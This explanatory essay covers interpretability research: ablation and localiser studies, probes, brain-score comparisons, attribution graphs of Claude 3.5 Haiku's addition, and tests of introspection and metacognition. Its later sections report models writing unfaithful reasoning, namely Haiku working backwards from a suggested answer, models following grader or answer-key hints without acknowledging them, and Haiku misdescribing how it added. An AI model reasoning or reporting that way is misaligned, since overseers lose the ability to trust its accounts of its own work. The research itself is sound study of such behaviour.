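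Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor, so missing data can't explain why the methods failed. They failed partly because they describe the activity of transistors or regions, whereas an explanation of the chip is about operations that many transistors carry out together. The choice of behaviours also contributed, because starting a game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

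### What a lesion can show

Neuroscientists call damage to part of a brain a lesion. Ablation is the equivalent in an AI model. Here are made-up test scores for a system before and after two lesions.

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 95% | 90% |
| Lesion A | 55% | 88% |
| Lesion B | 93% | 40% |

Lesion A alone would be a single dissociation, because it harms grammar and hardly affects arithmetic. This could mean that the damaged part handles grammar, or that the grammar test is more fragile, so any damage would lower its score first. Lesion B makes the second explanation unlikely, because it harms arithmetic and spares grammar. Together the two lesions form a double dissociation, which is much better evidence that the abilities depend on partly separate machinery.

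Two language disorders show a similar contrast in people. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense (*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, 2026).

Even a double dissociation can mislead. If removing one transistor from a chip stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the scores have the same pattern as those in the table, yet the chip has no separate machinery for each game. The inference to separate mechanisms works only when the tests correspond to real divisions in the system. Lesions can also harm an ability indirectly, as blindness harms reading, or seem harmless because another part takes over the damaged part's function.

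A lesion's effect may not even extend to a similar task. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal gave models Broca-like or Wernicke-like errors. The two kinds of set shared 383 heads, excluding those that tied in the rankings, compared with 156 expected by chance. Lesions chosen to produce one kind of error on a task about Cinderella rarely produced it on a task about a sandwich. So a model can make errors like a patient's without having a separate part responsible for each kind of error.

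### Localising language in a model

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localiser, a short experiment that compares two conditions. A person reads sentences and then lists of non-words, and the researchers pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did the same with language models in *The LLM Language Network*, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 items long. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 output values each, which gives 131,072 units. The researchers labelled the 1% that responded most strongly to sentences relative to non-words as the model's language units.

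AlKhamissi and colleagues then switched these units off in ten models. Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it completed the sentence correctly when the researchers switched off the same number of random units. Removing 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations when the units were language units and by 0.1 when they were random ones.

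The random control shows that these units matter more than most, but not that they matter only for language. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues couldn't find the same separation in the models, because a model without its language units can't understand any question.

The results for other abilities were mixed. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard with easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, they compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. Ablating these units had the expected effect on reasoning in three of ten models, and on theory of mind in four.

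Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, added a stricter control by also removing the units that the localiser ranked lowest. Across 16 models, removing the top 1% did not harm performance significantly more than removing the bottom 1% or a random 1%. On a maths benchmark, removing the bottom units did the most harm. Units from the arithmetic localiser mattered more for false-belief questions than units from the theory-of-mind localiser.

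The choice of comparison may explain part of this failure. A localiser subtracts whatever the two conditions have in common. If a model handles false beliefs and false photographs with the same mechanism, as Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B, the theory-of-mind localiser will miss the units the model uses to answer.

### A sharper comparison

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They ran each pair through a model and gave every neuron (a unit inside a layer) a score:

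score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for the original and 1 for the alternative, and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the changed detail and affects the answer, whereas a localiser checks only whether it responds.

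Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
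| Formal reasoning (maths, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation extended to four domains, and it held in all six models. Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could make them use the same neurons. GPT-2 is evidence against this explanation, because it represents the meanings of words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, and it showed only a division between language and everything else. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) addressed the vocabulary problem more directly in five smaller models. The models used different connections to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 than to spell it out in words, but similar connections to calculate with numerals and with number words.

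Removing language neurons hardly affected reasoning here, but it left AlKhamissi's models unable to understand anything. The two studies probably located different things, though both call them language. AlKhamissi's comparison of sentences with non-words finds units that a model needs to read any text. Comparing "the key is" with "the keys are", as in this study, finds neurons that carry one grammatical distinction.

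Han and colleagues' results are good evidence that these models use partly separate neurons for different kinds of task. Their claim that this organization mirrors the human brain is less well supported, because they assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about brain networks, but nobody has scanned people's brains during many of these tasks.

### Information that a model may not use

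A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations seem to contain that information. But a powerful probe can also succeed by learning the answers itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorize labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels used in the real task, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. The language model can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

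| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of activations) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes do equally well on the real labels, but the neural network does nearly as well on random labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about the language model.

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers can remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with tiny models trained on sequences such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, but on harder versions of the task, removing this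 information from the activations didn't lower accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when attention to a random position was blocked.

Other interventions suggested that the number of open brackets helped direct the model's attention to the matching bracket. Removing information from one place doesn't show that the model ignores it, because the model may use it somewhere else or may have already used it.

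Larger models can also contain information that they make little use of. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models represent which broader category a concept belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, researchers could often read the category from the activations, but changing the activations to represent a different category had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. In Llama 3.1 8B, both methods worked fairly well.

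### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also compare models with recordings of people's brains. They give a person and a model the same sentences, fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activations, and test it on sentences they held back. The accuracy of these predictions is the model's brain score. In one influential study of 43 models, GPT2-XL predicted the activity in one dataset as well as any model could be expected to, given the noise. Some researchers took this as a sign that the brain, like GPT-2, works by predicting the next word.

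*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) found a much simpler explanation for most of the match. People had read passages of three or four sentences, and brain activity recorded close together in time tends to be similar whatever the sentences mean. The earlier study had assigned sentences at random to fitting or testing, so a test sentence often had neighbours in the fitting data. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no information about language, only which sentences were close together in the same passage. It predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and it accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL could predict in one experiment and 63% in the other.

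The remedy is to keep whole passages together when splitting the data. This nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, with those that had predicted brain activity worst now predicting it best. With the better split, sentence length and position fully explained the score of an untrained GPT2-XL. Together with the meanings of individual words, they also explained much of the trained model's score. Only a small part of that score depended on how words combine in context.

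Controls can also be too strict. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required models to beat many alternatives, such as shuffled or time-shifted activations, and to pass several other tests. None of 146 comparisons between models and brains passed. An artificial signal planted in the data did pass, so the procedure could detect a match in principle. But when Jia compared brain recordings with other brain recordings, they passed the relevant checks on one dataset and failed on another. If one person's brain can fail to match another's, a model's failure on the second dataset is weak evidence that it differs from people.

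A model's resemblance to the brain could also be real but irrelevant to how it solves a task. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this by using scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of people completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They scored each attention head in 17 language models on how closely it resembled the brain activity and how much it contributed to the right answer. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.017, which is practically zero.

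They then removed heads in order of each score. Removing the heads that contributed most to the answer lowered performance by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads, while removing the most brain-like heads lowered it by up to 13 points more. Some of the brain-like heads attended to the odd item out, such as the B in AAABAAA, where people also tended to look. Removing heads of this type lowered performance less than removing random ones. The resemblance therefore seems to reflect how people and models take in the sequence more than how they work out what comes next.

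*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Models trained to match brain recordings less well did worse on language tests than similarly trained models that kept their match. Some of what makes a model resemble the brain may therefore matter to its performance, at least for language.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether common similarity measures can identify the right model of a brain. They replaced the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew, then checked whether the model with the matching design scored highest. The measures were unreliable, and the results depended heavily on which images were used. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) extends this approach to a simulated zebrafish, scoring candidate models both on predicting neural activity and on recovering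 the connections that produced it. Only the first test is possible on a real brain, because its true connections are mostly unknown.

### Better access, but no agreed parts

When a model's weights are public, researchers can record all of its internal activity, intervene on it exactly, and start each experiment from an identical copy. They used such interventions to trace how Llama tracks beliefs. If the developer saved copies during training, researchers can also study how a mechanism developed. Pinier and colleagues followed one small model through 19 stages of its training and found that the heads attending to the odd item out had never been very important for predicting repeated sequences.

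However, the simulated microprocessor was just as easy to record, alter and copy, and the methods still failed to explain it. Most results on language models also come from open models well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

Researchers have no agreed way to divide a model into parts. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated individual values in the outputs of layers, Han and colleagues ablated neurons within layers, and Pinier and colleagues ablated attention heads, while Kisako and colleagues studied the connections between components. These choices can lead to different answers about what is separate from what. Neuroscientists also disagree about how to divide the brain, as Jonas and Kording point out, but they can at least start from anatomy. Vision researchers can also compare a model's layers with a known sequence of processing stages in the brain. *Large Language Models as Modal Models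 in Linguistics* (2026) notes that language research has no such reference, and therefore no agreed standard for a successful match between a model and the brain.

The parts of a language model also have no evolved or designed function. A biologist can say that the heart is for pumping blood, since animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. An engineer can say what an adder on a chip is for because someone designed it to add. Training rewards a language model for its output as a whole and doesn't give any individual neuron a function. If removing some neurons lowers a model's score on false-belief stories, a researcher might call them "theory-of-mind neurons", but that label comes from the choice of test, and the neurons may do something quite different on other tasks. Researchers can avoid choosing such a label in advance by tracing the steps that lead to a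 particular answer, as attribution graphs are meant to do.

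## Tracing how a model adds and checking what it says

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. It could have memorized the sum, used the method children learn at school, or done something else. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied this sum using an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead a model from one prompt to one token of its answer.

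### How to build an attribution graph

A model's neurons make poor units for such a diagram, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for the neurons, made of units they call features. They trained it to reproduce the neurons' output while using few features at a time, which tends to give each feature a meaning people can recognize, such as "this number ends in 6". The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

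The replacement has an error of about 22% for Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the replacement's values differ from Haiku's. They also copy Haiku's attention, meaning which earlier tokens it uses. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but some of the output comes from error terms that nobody can interpret.

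An arrow in the graph shows how much one feature contributes to another. This contribution is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. A feature becomes active if the contributions it receives add up to more than its threshold. Suppose a feature for "6 + 9" has a threshold of 1.5. The feature "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5, so it contributes 1.0. The feature "ends in 9" has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2. Neither is enough alone, but together they contribute 2.2, so the "6 + 9" feature becomes active.

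Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

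### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, some features estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit.

| Step | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36 and the other near 60 | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Combine them | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the answer.

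The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. The model needs such entries because no feature can detect a particular sum in one step. Suppose a feature had to be active whenever a sum is 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, so these two problems together produce the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which pair the same first and second numbers differently. If the input passes the feature's threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also pass it for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

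When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened, the size path mostly survived, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, which doesn't fit the explanation that Haiku added the remaining digit to itself. That would explain 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but 6 + 6 would have given 92. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path and did not affect the last-digit path. This double dissociation within a single sum is good evidence that Haiku works out the two parts at least partly separately.

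### Haiku's own explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so Haiku had described the method taught in school but used a different one.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, so its explanations need not match how it adds. The error terms could still hide a carrying step, but even then, Haiku's explanation leaves out the rough estimate that the interventions suggest it used.

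### From one sum to a general ability

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but researchers can look for the same features in other text. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

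Test scores can't provide this kind of evidence for a general ability. Psychologists infer a shared ability when scores on different tasks correlate, whereas here researchers found the same mechanism in different tasks. But that mechanism is only one small part of addition. To find out how reliably Haiku adds, or whether it can add longer numbers, a tester would still have to give it many sums.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. One cause of failure is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to some parts of the text and not others. When Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it picked option B, 1945, because B was marked internally as correct, but not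 how it had recognized the right year.

Even the labels given to features can be wrong. The researchers first judged a "6 + 9" feature from examples of text alone and thought it detected sums ending in 5. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No one can list every relevant input for a feature that seems to represent, say, a harmful request.

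The interventions are also a fairly coarse check. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppressed whole groups of features and reported the layer where this had the largest effect. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well over many layers.

### Clocks, digits and rival explanations

Other researchers have explained addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They found that the models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like the hands of a clock. On a circle with ten positions, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving nine places on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of the answer. On a circle with 100 positions, the same procedure gives 95. The models also use circles with two and five positions, and a straight line for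 overall size. A line and a circle together make a helix:

number *a* → (*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)), with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the values their formula gave for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the real activations. However, they could not find the exact step that combines the two numbers' positions, and they say this "Clock" method may be one of several that models use.

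*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives a third explanation, in which separate groups of neurons produce each digit of the answer. The three explanations may be partly compatible. They come from different models, which split numbers into tokens differently. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features similar to rough and precise versions of the Clock method, although some, such as those for sums that start with 9, don't fit on a circle.

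Sometimes several explanations fit one network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and for "second but not first". They searched for every part of the network that could do the task perfectly by itself, and every consistent way to interpret that part as a series of logical steps. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations.

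When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000. Having to use the same neurons for many tasks might reduce the number in larger networks, and it did fall when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once. Nobody can count the explanations for a full language model, so it is unclear how serious the problem is there.

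Having several explanations matters less if they all predict the same behaviour. If their predictions differ, a researcher can look for an intervention that tells them apart. For example, damaging the entry for 6 + 9 should cause errors in sums with those last digits but in few others, while damaging the ten-position circle should cause errors in the last digit of every sum. Researchers should also check that an explanation still holds when the prompts are reworded. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes research in which the parts of a model that seemed responsible for a behaviour changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

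### Do reasoning traces mention the hint?

Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. A model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, so it can use the trace to work out the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku's written reasoning was unfaithful. They gave it a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku's reasoning led to that answer instead. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it found the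 right root whatever answer they suggested.

Most tests of faithfulness don't require looking inside the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Young checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint.

In an earlier study that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models Young tested acknowledged them 69.7% of the time overall, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher in Young's study, at 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit.

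The rates also depended on how Young decided whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for key phrases, and three other models judged the traces where it found none.

| Hint | Claude's judgment | Key phrases, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
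| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data with the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is probably large for the professor hint because a trace can mention the professor's opinion and then present a separate argument for the same answer. The program counted any such mention as an acknowledgment, while Claude looked for reliance on the hint. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers explain what they counted.

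A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence but suppress the acknowledgment when they answer. A final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, so the omission is weak evidence of suppression, but it is a good reason for testers to read the trace as well as the answer.

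Traces can mislead even when no one has planted a hint. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the activations of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. The models often settled before the trace stated the answer, then kept writing out reasoning.

A model can also give a correct answer with a nonsensical trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), small models trained on traces from unrelated problems still solved 82% of familiar kinds of problem, without ever writing a valid trace. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the trace led to it, though this result doesn't show that traces are useless to larger models.

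*Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends changing the trace to see whether the answer changes. If a tester changes a 7 to a 9 halfway through a calculation and the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. If such changes reliably alter the answer, the model is more likely to have used the trace to reach it.

### Asking a model about an inserted concept

A model's reports about its own internal state are usually hard to check because the tester doesn't know what that state is. Lindsey (2026) solved this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating the state. Lindsey found the pattern of activations that represents a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an inserted thought. Nothing in the conversation revealed the concept.

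Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, leading models in 2025, generally did best. VentureBeat reported that even under the best conditions, Claude succeeded only about 20% of the time. Models often added details about the experience that nobody could verify, but false alarms were rare. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be, which suggests that the ability comes largely from the later stages of training.

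The absence of false alarms shows that the insertion caused the reports, but not that the model noticed the insertion. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) points out that inserting a concept can make a model more likely to say yes to any question. A tester can check for this by inserting the concept and asking a question whose answer is obviously no. Naming the right concept is better evidence, but the insertion also makes related words more likely, so a model might name the concept without noticing the insertion.

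*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent something about those states, such as "something altered my normal processing". Inserting a concept into the model's activations meets the first condition by design. But the paper finds no evidence that models monitor their own internal states. It concludes that their reports reflect only that something is unusual, not that anyone has changed their activations.

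### Declining a question or betting on an answer

Researchers can't ask animals how confident they are, so they test metacognition by letting the animals act on their confidence. A monkey might choose between taking a memory test, with a large reward for a right answer, and skipping it for a smaller reward. If the monkey tends to skip the tests it would have failed, it may be sensitive to how well it remembers.

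Suppose a subject gets 60 of 100 questions right when it has to answer all of them. In a second round with the same questions, it is allowed to decline some, and it declines 50. If it declines at random, it should have got about 30 of those 50 right in the first round. If it got only 20 right, it is declining questions that it tends to fail.

This approach suits language models because they are trained on many descriptions of confidence and doubt, and can repeat them without drawing on any internal state. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) instead tests models by their choices in unfamiliar games. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. Most models tended to delegate questions when the probabilities they had assigned to the possible answers indicated uncertainty. This tendency remained after controlling for surface features of the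 questions, but the evidence was limited.

In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its first answer to a question was wrong and has to answer again without seeing that answer. To avoid repeating the mistake, it has to predict what it would have said. Models did relatively badly at this, and those that did well often did not do well in the Delegate Game. A model's ability to judge how likely it is to be right may therefore be separate from its ability to predict what it would say.

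Declining a question or betting on an answer doesn't prove that a subject is consulting its own knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that a model could simply be less confident about questions that look difficult. People use such cues too. In one experiment, they were more confident of remembering words printed in large type. A tester can check whether a model's choices match its own mistakes better than they match other models' mistakes. If they don't, the general difficulty of the questions is enough to explain the choices.

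Lindsey and colleagues found a cue of this kind inside Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. So Haiku answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku made up a sport. The mechanism also fails without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar.

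The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which long reasoning traces improved models' answers but made the models worse at judging whether those answers were right. It also reports that rewarding accurate self-assessment during training made models' statements of confidence more accurate.

### From attribution graphs to translated activations

Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's processing very complex even for simple prompts. They called their method a stepping stone and thought they would quite likely publish significantly different ones later. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, describes his team's change of direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now tests its methods on measurable tasks related to safety problems in current models.

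Another approach is to train a system to describe a model's activations in ordinary language, so nobody has to label features or follow arrows by hand. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* mentions research that does this.

A translation can be fluent and wrong, like Haiku's account of carrying the 1. A translator that has learned how people usually add might describe carrying the 1 no matter what the activations contain. Testers can check for this with cases where the activations differ from the obvious explanation. They could insert a concept into the activations that the conversation doesn't mention and see whether the translation includes it, or translate the activations for 36 + 59 and see whether the rough estimate near 92 appears.
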